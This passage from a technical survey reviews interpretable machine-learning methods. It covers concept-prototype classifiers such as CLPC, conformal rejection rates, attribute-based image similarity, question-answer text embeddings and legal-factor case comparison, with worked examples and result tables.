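The class-level prototype classifier (CLPC) of Zhang and colleagues, the source of the earlier eight-concept example, applies the same idea to concept bottleneck models. It represents each class with a prototype, a single vector of 0s and 1s over the concepts, which it learns from data instead of taking from a person. CLPC predicts the class whose prototype p_j has the smallest L1 distance, d(ĉ, p_j), from the image's soft concept scores. In the formulas below, ĉ_k is the predicted score for concept k, and p_jk is 1 if the prototype of class j includes that concept.

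The table below shows the paper's example as class A. It also includes an invented class B, which has concept 7 in place of concept 1, to show how the method chooses between classes.

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Prototype A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Mismatch with A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
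| Prototype B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Mismatch with B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The image gets label A. Of the 1.4, 0.6 comes from the four concepts that A should have and 0.8 from the four it should lack. Zhang and colleagues draw this as a bar chart, with one colour for the shortfall on expected concepts and another for the unexpected ones.

Concept 7 contributes the most to the distance to A, but it did not affect the choice between A and B, because its score of 0.5 is equally far from 0 and 1. The 0.4 gap between the classes comes entirely from concept 1. Concept 7 is still the best one to check, because if the image does show it, a score of 1 raises the distance to A to 1.9, lowers the distance to B to 1.3, and changes the label. An explanation of the label therefore needs to list the mismatches with the runner-up as well as those with the winning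 class.

A little algebra shows what kind of classifier this is. When every p_jk is 0 or 1, the distance is

$$d(\hat c,p_j)=\sum_k \hat c_k-\sum_k p_{jk}\,(2\hat c_k-1)$$

The first sum is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is nearest. The second sum covers only the concepts on the class's list, and each concept counts in favour of the class if its score is above 0.5 and against it if the score is below. CLPC is therefore a linear classifier in which every weight takes one of two values. *LLC* (2021), which learns short binary codes for images and classes, similarly compares choosing the nearest class code to choosing the class with the largest dot product in an ordinary linear classifier.

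Both CLPC and logistic regression are linear, but CLPC can draw fewer boundaries because it can't give one concept more weight than another. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless motivate CLPC partly by the limited expressive power of logistic regression. CLPC's advantage is that a person can read a class as a short list of concepts. For melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the paper gives a possible list of six visual signs, including streaks, blotches and a blue-white veil.

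### Learning the lists

The training is sequential, with the image network frozen while the program learns the prototypes. During this stage each p_jk can take any value between 0 and 1, so that small adjustments are possible. For an image of class y, with L classes in all, the main term of the loss is

$$\mathcal L_p=d(\hat c,p_y)-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{j\neq y}d(\hat c,p_j)$$

This rewards prototypes that are near the images of their own class and far, on average, from the images of other classes. There is also a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the p_jk, which favours short lists. A binarisation penalty adds up p_jk(1 − p_jk), which is 0.25 when p_jk is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9 and zero when it is exactly 0 or 1. After training, the program rounds each value to 0 or 1, with 0.5 rounding up.

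Suppose every class has the same number of images and every prototype contains only 0s and 1s. The loss is then lowest when a class lists exactly those concepts whose average score is higher in that class than in the other classes by more than a margin set by the sparsity penalty. These are not always the concepts that most images of the class show. If 40% of one species' photographs show an eye ring and 10% of other species' photographs do, the loss is lower when the eye ring is listed. If nearly every photograph of every species shows wings, the loss is lower when wings are left off. A missing entry counts as "should be absent", so a bird with visible wings is then about 1 further from its own prototype than if wings were listed.

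The gradual training may not end exactly at this optimum. But a prototype is closer to a list of what makes the class unusual than to a description of a typical member, so reading it as a typical member may be misleading.

The loss also treats all the other classes alike. Moving a sparrow's prototype away from albatrosses reduces the loss as much as moving it away from another sparrow, and nothing prevents two similar species from ending up with the same list. Older distance-learning methods handled this more directly. Rudin and colleagues describe one that pulls each training case towards chosen neighbours of its own class and pushes away "imposters" from other classes only until they are at least one unit further off than those neighbours, which concentrates the learning on the cases likely to cause mistakes.

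### Accuracy and refusals

Zhang and colleagues compared CLPC with logistic regression on the same predicted concepts. They used the CUB birds and two other datasets. Derm7pt has 2,000 images of skin lesions, with seven clinical concepts and five diagnoses. RIVAL10 has 26,000 images of ten everyday classes, with 18 concepts. All results are percentages.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Logistic regression | CLPC | Rejected, logistic regression | Rejected, CLPC |
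|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 94.86 | 76.46 | 76.01 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| Derm7pt | 88.38 | 66.33 | 64.81 | 0 | 0 |
| RIVAL10 | 99.71 | 99.17 | 98.96 | 5.07 | 5.37 |

CLPC is slightly less accurate on every dataset. On the standard CUB test set of 5,794 photographs, it trails by 0.45 points, or about 26 birds. The paper's most useful result is that replacing learned weights with lists of 0s and 1s lowers accuracy only slightly on these datasets.

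On CUB the network gets about 95% of the concepts right, but only 76% of the labels. One might hope that errors of 5% would wash out over so many concepts, and under ideal conditions they would. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) derives the error rate for choosing the nearest class by Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two binary lists differ. For N yes/no decisions that are each wrong with probability p, and K classes whose lists are random, the error rate is

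$$P_e=\sum_{r=0}^{N}\binom{N}{r}p^r(1-p)^{N-r}\Big[1-\big(1-F_N(r)\big)^{K-1}\Big]$$

F_N(r) is the probability that a random list of length N differs from the predicted list in at most r places. The first part of each term is the chance of exactly r mistakes, and the bracket is the chance that some wrong class is then at least as close as the right one. With 200 classes, 20 concepts and p = 0.05, the sum is about 3%.

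Real birds are much harder to classify than this because related species share most of their features. If two gull species differ on three of 312 concepts, only the scores on those three can separate them, however accurate the other 309 are. Concept errors also tend to occur together, since a branch in front of the head hides the beak, crown and eye at once.

The last two columns of the table come from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance from each image in a separate, labelled calibration set to the prototype of its true class, and find the cut-off that 95% of these distances fall within. For a new image, they return every class within that distance. In the example above, a cut-off of 1.5 would return only A, and a cut-off of 2 would return both classes. A cut-off of 1 would return an empty set, so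 the program would not label the image. If the calibration and test images are statistically alike, the set contains the true class at least 95% of the time.

On CUB, the paper reports a set accuracy of 94.97% for CLPC, but 53.3% of the sets are empty. An empty set cannot contain the true species, so the 94.97% can only refer to the non-empty sets. Out of 1,000 test photographs, CLPC would reject 533 and return a single species for the other 467, of which about 443 would be correct. The true species is therefore in the set for about 44% of all photographs, far below the 95% target. Logistic regression also falls short, at about 65%. On RIVAL10, the same calculation gives about 95% for both methods, as it should. The paper reports that accuracy on CUB is much lower in testing than in training, so a likely explanation for the shortfall on CUB is that the calibration distances were too small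 to represent the test images.

Refusing to label can still be worthwhile if the refused images are mostly ones the program would have mislabelled. Per 1,000 CUB photographs, CLPC's refusals would remove about 216 of its 240 errors, but also about 317 correct labels. Logistic regression's would remove about 180 of its 235 errors and only 115 correct labels. The two methods refuse different numbers of images, so the comparison is not like-for-like, but it doesn't suggest that distance to a prototype is an especially good sign that a label is wrong. Part of the reason may be that the sum of all the scores in the formula above affects the distance but not the label, so CLPC can refuse an image because of its scores on concepts irrelevant to the choice.

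On Derm7pt, neither method refused any images. CLPC's sets contained the right diagnosis more often than logistic regression's (94.43% against 87.34%), but they were larger, averaging 3.38 of the five diagnoses compared with 2.15. CLPC therefore ruled out fewer than two diagnoses on average, which may not help a doctor much.

CLPC was more accurate than logistic regression when the concept scores were noisy, especially at moderate and high noise. For each test image, the team picked a share of the concepts at random, from 0% to 50%, and moved each score to a random value on the other side of 0.5. They repeated this 100 times per dataset. Both methods lost accuracy as the noise grew. The team's explanation for CLPC's advantage is that logistic regression can put a large weight on one concept, so a single error there does more damage. The simulated errors fall on concepts independently, so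 the test does not cover cases like the branch in front of the bird's head, which can cause errors in several concepts at once.

The distance can also be used to decide which concepts to correct first when a prediction is wrong. Once the true class is known, CLPC ranks the concepts by their mismatch with that class's prototype, which the paper calls the gain. It sets the concept with the largest gain to the prototype's value, predicts again, and repeats this until the label is right. Suppose the true class in the example is B. Concept 1 has the largest mismatch, 0.7, and setting it to 0 lowers the distance to B to 1.1 and raises the distance to A to 2.1, so one correction is enough. For logistic regression, the gain is the mismatch multiplied by the concept's weight. Ranking by gain required fewer corrections than ranking by weight alone, and CLPC required slightly more corrections than logistic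 regression with gains.

Unlike a person correcting the scores, the procedure needs the correct class in advance, and it sets concept 1 to 0 whether or not the image shows it. It can also waste corrections. If concept 6 had scored 0.1, it would be first in B's ranking, but correcting it would change both distances by the same amount because both classes list it.

### Prototypes or stored photographs

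Rudin and colleagues divide case-based reasoning into nearest-neighbour methods and prototype methods. CLPC is a prototype method, and its 200 bird prototypes could fit in a small table. Storing the concept vector of every training photograph would take more space and searching, but would allow for variety within a class.

Take a species in which males have a red cap and plain wings, (1, 0), and females have a plain cap and barred wings, (0, 1). A second species always has both, (1, 1), and that is its prototype. If the first species has the prototype (1, 0), its males are at distance 0, but its females are at distance 2 and only 1 from the other species. With (0, 1) the males go wrong instead, and with (0, 0) every bird of the first species is tied between the two. No single list works. A k-NN vote has no such trouble, because each male matches the stored males and each female matches the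 stored females. (Logistic regression could also separate the two species, by requiring both features before choosing the second.)

Unlike a prototype, an individual precedent also has information beyond its concept scores. For example, a doctor can find out what happened next to an earlier patient. If a stored label turns out to be wrong, removing that precedent affects only the queries that had it among their neighbours. However, each stored vector contains its own prediction errors, which a class-wide list averages out. One photograph taken in bad light could become the nearest neighbour of other photographs taken in bad light.

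Voting among the k nearest photographs gives the same result as using one prototype per class if the stored vectors come from by-class labels, meaning concept labels shared by all images of a class. Every stored photograph of a species then has the same vector and is at the same distance from any query. The vote is therefore unanimous, as long as k is no larger than the number of photographs per species and no two species are equally near. The stored vectors vary within a class only if the program stores the extractor's own predictions or annotators label each image separately.

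Hard scores can also cause ties. In the eight-concept example, rounding the scores puts the image at distance 1 from prototype A and also from prototype B, which differs from the image only on concept 1, although the soft scores had put A clearly ahead.

Ties become more common when the program stores cases. Seven yes/no concepts allow only 128 vectors, so if a program stored Derm7pt's 2,000 images with hard scores, each vector would represent more than 15 images on average. A vote among the five nearest images would often have to choose them from a larger group at the same distance. If the program takes them in file order, the label may depend on that order. The program could instead count every image at the tied distance or use the soft scores to break the tie. The 2026 formula above avoids the issue by counting every tie as an error.

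No published study appears to store the predicted concept vectors of training images and label new images by a k-NN vote over them, so nobody seems to have measured how much the individual stored images help or hurt. *CoProNN* (2024) uses a similar method for a different purpose. It collects example images for each concept and finds an input's nearest neighbours among them in an image classifier's feature space. The neighbours vote on which concepts the input shows, and these concepts explain the label that the classifier has already chosen.

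### When relevance depends on the pair

The closest available evidence on stored cases comes from a baseline in *Effectively Leveraging Attributes for Visual Similarity* (2021), where Mishra, Zhang and colleagues propose a different method. They object to predicting attributes for each image separately, because this discards how an attribute looks. For example, CUB may mark two birds of different species as having a yellow breast when the shades are quite different. Their model, PAN, compares the two images' embeddings before scoring the named attributes.

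PAN takes the absolute difference between the two embeddings, coordinate by coordinate, and computes two numbers for each attribute from it. One is a score ρ between 0 and 1 and the other is a relevance ω, with the relevances adding up to 1. The similarity of the pair is

$$p=\sum_m \rho_m\,\omega_m$$

Suppose two images score 0.9 on yellow breast and 0.2 on beak shape. If the two attributes are equally relevant, the similarity is 0.55. If the model gives the breast a relevance of 0.1 because the shades differ, leaving 0.9 for the beak, the similarity falls to 0.27. PAN can make this adjustment because it computes relevance from both images. The weighted distances discussed earlier could not, since even a local weighting fixes a stored case's weights before the query arrives.

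Mishra and colleagues tested PAN on bird species it had not been trained on. Each test used five species with five labelled photographs apiece, and PAN assigned each query photograph to the species whose photographs were most similar to it on average. Its accuracy was 92.77%, which fell to 85.25% when a plain average of the scores replaced the relevances.

The baseline predicts attributes for each image separately, as a concept extractor does, and then learns a single layer that turns two attribute lists into a similarity. It reached 92.21%, only about half a point below PAN, so comparing a query with individual stored photographs through predicted attributes can work well on birds. This figure is not comparable to CLPC's 76%, because the learned layer is not a plain distance and choosing among five species is far easier than choosing among CUB's usual 200.

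The baseline did much worse on clothes. In a harder version of a test in which a model picks from ten candidates the item that best completes an outfit, the baseline scored 52.9% against PAN's 69.7%. Clothes that go well together often have different attributes. Black and orange may match, but perhaps not when the outfit also has red in it, and a count of shared attributes can't capture that.

PAN's terms are harder to interpret than their names suggest. Training PAN requires converting attribute labels for single images into labels for pairs. Of the several rules tried, the best one for clothes marks an attribute as 1 if either item has it. Under this rule, the score for "yellow breast" indicates whether at least one of the two birds has a yellow breast, not whether the birds are alike. On birds, the rules gave accuracies between 92.60% and 92.77%, and a version without attribute labels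 also reached 92.60%. The best weight for the attribute loss was 0.00001, so training barely required the scores to match their names. Larger weights improved attribute recognition but not classification.

Most attributes also moved considerably up and down the relevance ranking across three training runs from the same starting point. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the scores were too noisy to agree reliably with human intuition, especially on birds. Letting relevance depend on the pair improved accuracy, but on CUB the relevance scores should not be trusted as explanations.

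Another approach uses attributes only to explain a similarity model after it has been trained. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, take any model that scores how well two images go together, find the image regions that most affect the score, and choose the attribute that best fits those regions. The explanation can differ by direction, so that a ring matches a necklace because of "black" and the necklace matches the ring because of "golden". The attribute is a plausible label for the match, but the model doesn't use it to calculate the similarity.

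### Concepts without names

The methods so far start with a list of names and have trouble making the scores fit them. *MCPNet* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2024) starts without names. It divides the channels of a trained image network into groups (of 32 channels for two of the networks used) and treats each group as a possible concept. One part of the loss pushes the groups to respond to different things. For each group, the method finds the main direction of the activations across the whole dataset and calls it a concept prototype. These prototypes stand for concepts, unlike CLPC's, which stand for classes.

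An image's score on a concept is the best match between the concept's direction and any part of the image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The program averages the scores over each class's training images and gives a new image the class with the most similar average. It compares them using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Like an L1 distance, this divergence can be written as a sum with one non-negative term per concept, so in principle a person can see which concepts set an image apart from a class.

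MCPNet, which was trained without concept labels, was about as accurate as an ordinary network with the same architecture. With ResNet50, a common image network, it scored 93.92% on a set of 50 animal classes, against 94.92% for the ordinary network, and 80.15% on CUB, against 77.94%. After training on some of the animal classes, it classified the others from five photographs of each class with 73.79% accuracy, compared with 60.55% for the ordinary network's features under the same procedure.

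The drawback is that concepts such as concept 12 have no names. For each concept, Wang and colleagues show the five images that respond most strongly, with the responding regions highlighted, and leave the naming to the viewer, much as with the sparse autoencoder directions described earlier. Concepts from the early layers are often colours, and those from later layers are more often parts of an object or whole objects. Some have no recognisable meaning. Wang and colleagues call these "null" prototypes and suggest that the network needed fewer concepts than they had allowed for, but the null prototypes still contribute terms to the divergence. *Attributable Visual Similarity Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) leaves the reader with even more to interpret, since it traces the similarity of two images back to unnamed coordinates in several layers of a network.

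## Can texts be compared by their answers to readable questions?

Palatucci and colleagues described a dog by the answers to five yes/no questions about it, and a text can be described the same way. Each coordinate of the text's vector is the answer to a written question, 1 for yes and 0 for no, so anyone can understand what the coordinate means. The hard parts are finding good questions and answering them for thousands of texts. Most recent systems use large language models (LLMs) for at least some of this work.

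### Two texts and three questions

Suppose the questions are "Is it about health?", "Does it describe research?" and "Is it about food?". Text A reports a trial in which daily walks lowered blood pressure, so its vector is (1, 1, 0). Text B is a news story about a hospital that is short of nurses, so its vector is (1, 0, 0). The systems in this section mostly compare such vectors by cosine similarity, which for lists of 0s and 1s becomes

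$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i}}$$

The numerator counts the questions with a yes answer for both texts, and each sum in the denominator counts the yes answers for one text. A and B share one yes answer, and A has two in total while B has one, so the similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The texts are similar because both are about health, and the score is below 1 because only A describes research.

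An L1 distance would also give credit for shared noes. A and B disagree on one question, so they are at distance 1. Text C, about a plan to widen a road, is (0, 0, 0), and it is also at distance 1 from B, although the two have nothing in common. With thousands of questions, most answers for most texts are no, and two unrelated texts would agree on nearly everything. Cosine similarity ignores shared noes. (It has no value for C, which has no yes answers, but that should be rare with a long list.)

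Three questions are too few, because any story about a hospital's budget or car park would get the same vector as B and tie with it.

### Asking a language model every question

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents QA-Emb, a method that prompts an LLM with the text and each question. It requires no network training, only learning which questions to ask.

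Their main test used the answers for each ten-word stretch of a story to predict the brain responses of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of stories in a scanner. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions from six different prompts, and a statistical selection step then shortened the list. For one participant, 29 questions predicted the responses slightly better than an older readable method with 985 features, with a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118. The full method was about 7% behind the best opaque language-model embedding on average. The short list of 29 questions makes this the most readable result in the section, although the test used regression and did not compare texts with each other.

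QA-Emb was much weaker at finding similar texts. The experiment used 4,000 search queries, 5,210 documents and 2,000 generated questions, with one weight per question learned from a quarter of the queries. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the right document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, then averages over queries. QA-Emb scored 0.45, compared with 0.37 for word counts and 0.77 for BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to the query's rarer words. BM25 is readable too, since its score is a sum over words. Combining QA-Emb with BM25 gave 0.80, a small gain over BM25 alone.

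In a test on four collections of labelled texts, including film reviews and news, irrelevant questions did as much harm as irrelevant features do in an ordinary k-NN classifier. The test started with 100 questions, 25 written for each collection. The researchers measured how much further apart texts of different classes were than texts of the same class. This gap doubled from 0.095 to 0.191 when GPT-4 selected the questions relevant to each collection, about 26 on average.

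The answers can also be wrong. The team tested four LLMs on 54 yes/no classification tasks, and average accuracy was fairly high but some tasks went badly. On "Is the input about math research?" accuracy was close to chance, because the texts that should have got a no came from other quantitative fields and the models answered yes to most of them. In a similarity measure, a question like this adds a shared yes to nearly every pair of texts in the collection, so seeing it in the list of shared answers would tell the reader nothing.

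QA-Emb's other problem is that it needs a separate LLM call for each question about each text. To reduce the number of calls, Benara and colleagues trained a smaller network to answer all 674 questions at once. It matched the LLM's answers 88.5% of the time on new stories, and its answers predicted brain responses almost as well as the LLM's.

### Questions that separate similar texts

A question is useful only if some texts get a yes and others get a no. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, designed their system, CQG-MBQA, around this requirement. In their example, the task is to separate whales and dolphins from sharks, giraffes and eagles. "Does it live in water?" fails because sharks do too, and "Is it a mammal?" fails because giraffes are mammals. Asking whether the animal hunts by echolocation works, and the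 answer would also be yes for bats, which were not in the example.

To find such questions for texts in general, the team computed opaque embeddings of 6.8 million texts and grouped them into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, they showed GPT-4o-mini (a small, cheap LLM) 6 texts from the cluster, 18 from the nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere. They asked it for ten questions whose answer would be yes for all 6 texts from the cluster and no for the other 36.

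They then tested each question on ten more texts, five from the cluster and five from outside it. A question's quality is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. If the answer is yes for all five texts inside and one of the five outside, the quality is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. They kept up to four questions per cluster and dropped near-duplicates, which left 9,614 questions.

Asking an LLM roughly 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would have cost $244,551, even with GPT-4o-mini. Sun and colleagues instead had an LLM answer each question for only 1,000 texts, then trained a small classifier per question to imitate its answers. This reduced the estimated cost to $41.

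The classifiers agree with the LLM on 96% of answers for texts they were not trained on. A program that always answered no would agree on 88%, because the LLM answered no that often in this test. Yes answers matter more, because only they add to the similarity. The LLM had answered no in 26% of the cases where the classifiers answered yes.

The paper's example compares the titles of two studies, one on cocoa and mental function in older people and one on dark chocolate and blood pressure. Both get a yes for being about personal health and for using data from human participants, and only the first gets a yes for being aimed at neurological conditions. These answers are reasonable and would help a reader see what the studies share. But both also get a yes for being "intended for educational purposes", which would be true of almost any scientific article.

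### Scores against opaque embeddings

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, extended the method to questions at four levels of detail. They split the same 6.8 million texts into 40 broad clusters, then split every cluster into five, three times in a row. At each level they generated questions by contrast, and the questions become more specific at lower levels. The second, third and fourth levels have 861, 3,462 and 13,914 questions.

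The table compares these levels with earlier methods on three tasks. Each score is an average over six or seven datasets, and 100 is perfect. The similarity score is the rank correlation between the method's similarities and human ratings of sentence pairs. The clustering score measures how well groups formed from the vectors match known categories. The retrieval score is higher when a method places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

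| Method | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, level 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| Hierarchy, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| Hierarchy, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| CQG-MBQA (2024) | 9,614 | 77.60 | 35.48 | 29.97 |
| BM25 (word matching) | none | – | – | 43.23 |
| Sentence-BERT (opaque) | none | 80.02 | 38.87 | 48.31 |
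| UAE-Large-V1 (opaque) | none | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

Comparing texts by their answers to readable questions works nearly as well as Sentence-BERT, a small and widely used opaque model, on similarity and clustering. It trails UAE-Large-V1 by about seven points on similarity and four on clustering. These opaque models are a few years old, so the gap to current ones may be larger.

In retrieval, however, even simple word matching (BM25) beats all the question-based methods on average, though results vary a lot by dataset. Level 4 scored 69.66 against BM25's 68.42 on a sample of ordinary web searches, but 8.36 against 32.08 on a collection about nutrition and medicine. Level 4 probably did worse there because a person searching for one particular compound wants texts that name it, and no list of general-purpose questions can include every compound.

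Sun and colleagues also compared their questions with a set written in the style of QA-Emb, where the LLM saw example texts but no contrasting ones. The QA-Emb-style questions scored 65.20 on similarity, against 77.60 for their own. The same kind of trained classifier answered both sets, so the comparison covers only the questions and does not show how QA-Emb would do with an LLM answering them.

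### Hundreds of shared answers

With 9,614 questions, two texts can share a very large number of yes answers. Sun and colleagues call this number the cognitive load of a comparison, because a person must read that many questions to see where the similarity comes from. For texts A and B above it is 1. On the sentence-similarity datasets it averaged 449 for CQG-MBQA and 1,467 for the questions in the style of QA-Emb. A method that only counts shared word pieces had a load of 6, but its similarity score was 56.22. Writing questions by contrast therefore improved both accuracy and readability, but a list of 449 questions is still far too long. Reading it would take 37 minutes at five seconds per question, and each question would account for about 0.2% of the similarity.

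The cognitive load also leaves out the questions that only one of the two texts answers with yes, such as the research question for A and B. A person needs these questions to understand why the texts are not more alike, so the full explanation includes more questions than the cognitive load counts.

Using fewer questions or a higher threshold for yes answers shortens the list, but either can make the similarity worse. For CQG-MBQA, the similarity score rises with the number of questions and levels off at around 3,000, while the load keeps growing. Each classifier produces a probability, and the system records a yes if this is above the threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer yes answers and a lighter load, but it may lose finer distinctions between texts. Oda and colleagues found that performance on all three tasks was best at a threshold of about 0.3. At that threshold, the system records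 some yes answers even though the classifier's probability for no is higher, and Oda and colleagues warn that people may disagree with answers from a very low threshold.

The hierarchy offers a better trade-off. Level 3 has a quarter as many questions as level 4 and is only half a point worse on similarity, so Oda and colleagues recommend it as the best balance. Its loss on retrieval is more serious, at over four points. They also compared levels using equal numbers of questions, by randomly sampling from the deeper levels. At a threshold of 0.3, general and specific questions did about equally well. At 0.7, the general ones tended to do better, because the answer to most specific questions was then no for almost every text.

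The main idea is to calculate similarity with specific questions but show the reader general ones. The program turns each question into a statement. A second network, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, then finds the general question that the specific one most strongly implies, searching only the larger cluster that contains the specific question's cluster. If several shared questions lead to the same general question, the reader sees it once.

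In the paper's example, a search query asks what level of blood pressure is too low, and a text answers it. The excerpt lists four specific questions to which both get a yes, and two general ones replace them. "Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process?" sensibly becomes a question about improving understanding or skills. "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", which does not follow, since an article about hospital billing could be clinical without mentioning the body. For many pairs of levels, the network gave the implication a probability above one half for just over two-thirds of the questions, so a fair number of replacements may be as loose as the second one here.

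Replacing specific questions with general ones in the list does not reduce accuracy, because the similarity is still calculated from the specific questions. But the list no longer shows the reader that calculation. If two texts share thirty specific questions about heart disease and one about money, the list could have one line for each topic, and the reader would not know that almost all of the similarity came from heart disease. Printing the number of specific questions beside each line would fix that. The procedure also never checks whether the system's classifier would answer yes to the general question for both texts, so the list could include a question that the classifier would answer with no for one of them.

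Both groups measured readability by counting questions and did not test it on readers.

### The opaque embedding behind the questions

CQG-MBQA and the hierarchical method both start from UAE-Large-V1, the opaque model in the last row of the table, and they depend on it twice.

First, UAE-Large-V1 determines which questions the LLM writes, because its embeddings produce both the clusters and the neighbouring clusters that provide the contrasting texts. If it places two kinds of text close together, they will probably fall in the same cluster, and the LLM will never be given one as a contrast to the other. For example, if it barely separates contracts that allow a tenant to leave early from contracts that forbid it, the list might have no question about that difference, though a lawyer would consider it vital, and nothing in the readable questions would reveal the gap.

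The second dependence is more serious, because the classifiers never receive the text. Each one receives only the text's embedding. In symbols, the answer to question i for text t is

$$y_i=\mathbf 1\big[\sigma(C_i(\mathrm{Enc}(t)))>\tau\big]$$

where Enc(t) is the frozen UAE-Large-V1 embedding, C_i is the small network for question i, σ turns its output into a probability and τ is the threshold. In the hierarchical method, each C_i takes the 1,024 embedding coordinates, reduces them to eight numbers and then to one. It learns from LLM answers for about 100 texts per question, compared with 1,000 in CQG-MBQA.

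Two texts with the same embedding must therefore get the same answer to every question. If the embedding has lost the difference between the two kinds of contract, adding a question about early exit would not bring it back. Texts with similar embeddings will also tend to get the same wrong answers, so a mistake can appear as a shared yes and add to the similarity. Each answer is an estimate of what an LLM would have said, based on numbers with no assigned meaning. A person who sees "Is there mention of commonly accepted blood pressure thresholds?" answered with yes will naturally but wrongly assume that something looked for thresholds in the text.

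QA-Emb in its original form avoids both problems, since its questions come from prompts and the LLM reads the text to answer each one. (The LLM is itself an opaque network, which raises a wider question about concept extractors.) *LDIR* (2025) replaces the questions with a set of anchor texts that are far apart from each other. Each coordinate measures how closely a new text relates to one anchor, and far fewer coordinates are needed. A reader can look at the anchor text but has to guess which aspect of it the score reflects.

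### Factors that lawyers chose

Lawyers have long compared cases by naming what they have in common, and researchers in AI and law began building programs around this practice decades before language models could answer questions. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) describes two classic systems for trade secret disputes. HYPO represented the facts that favour one side or the other as "dimensions", and its successor CATO used 26 "factors", or typical patterns of fact. For example, one factor that helps the plaintiff is that the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, and one that helps the defendant is that anyone could have learned the information by taking the product apart.

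A CATO case is a set of such factors, much like a list of yes answers, but it is more informative because each factor favours one side and has a reason behind it. CATO has thirteen factors for the plaintiff and thirteen for the defendant. In the list that *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) reproduces, disclosing information in negotiations counts against the plaintiff because "Plaintiff gave his property away." A generated question such as "Is there an emphasis on the importance of variables?" has no such reason attached.

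The comparison depends on which side each factor favours. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), when a plaintiff cites an earlier case that a plaintiff won, the defendant can cite a counterexample, a case at least as relevant that favours the defendant. The defendant can also argue that the plaintiff's precedent differs from the present case, either because the present case lacks a factor that helped the earlier plaintiff or because it has a factor that helps the defendant and was missing from the precedent.

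Suppose that in a new case the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, the plaintiff took security measures, and anyone could have taken the product apart. Two precedents, both won by the plaintiff, also involved a nondisclosure agreement and security measures. In the first, a former employee brought the plaintiff's materials along. In the second, the plaintiff had disclosed its information in negotiations. Neither precedent involved a product that anyone could take apart.

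Both precedents differ from the new case on two factors, so an unweighted L1 distance treats them as equally close, but a lawyer would not. Against the first precedent, the defendant can raise both differences. Against the second, the defendant can raise only the product that anyone could take apart, because the disclosure made the earlier plaintiff's case harder and that plaintiff still won. Giving disclosure a smaller weight would not solve this in general, since the new plaintiff would point to an extra disclosure in a precedent that the defendant won. A distance ignores the direction of a difference, which often matters in legal argument.

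The drawback of these systems is the work of marking the factors. Legal experts labelled the 172 trade-secret cases that HYPO, CATO and later programs used, according to *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021). In *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley name the effort of representing cases by hand as an obstacle to wider use. Their program SMILE assigned factors to a text automatically, and a second program, IBP, predicted the outcome from them. IBP predicted well when people had marked the factors, but SMILE's marking was much weaker, so the two together had only some success.

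LLMs have narrowed this gap. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) used 174 court opinions on whether police had reasonable suspicion to detain a driver for drug trafficking. It represented each opinion as a list of 0s and 1s, one per factor, and trained two standard classifiers, neither a nearest-neighbour method, to predict the court's decision. The scores below are correlations between predicted and actual decisions, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

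| Who wrote the list of factors | Who marked the opinions | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Experts | Llama 3 70B | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Experts | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| LLM, then edited by a person | Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| LLM, then edited by a person | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| LLM only | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.20 |

With the experts' list, Llama's marking was nearly as useful as the expert's. The choice of list mattered more than who did the marking. The best score with a list that no person had edited was 0.36, and Llama did worse than GPT-4o with such lists. The person who edited the factors knew nothing about this area of law beforehand and had read only three cases and some guidelines, so even a little human judgment may help a lot.

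The test used only about 35 opinions, though, a fifth of the 174, so one changed prediction can move the score by about 0.08. That is more than the difference between Llama's marking and the expert's. The task was also easier than real prediction, because the factors came from passages in which the judges explained their decisions, and a lawyer with a new client has no such passage.

In 2026, Zhang and Ashley tested whether LLMs represent the 26 CATO factors internally. They generated thousands of passages of two to four sentences, each expressing a chosen factor, and had other LLMs check the labels. A human check of 220 passages agreed with 217 of the labels. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of three small LLMs then detected every factor almost perfectly in new passages.

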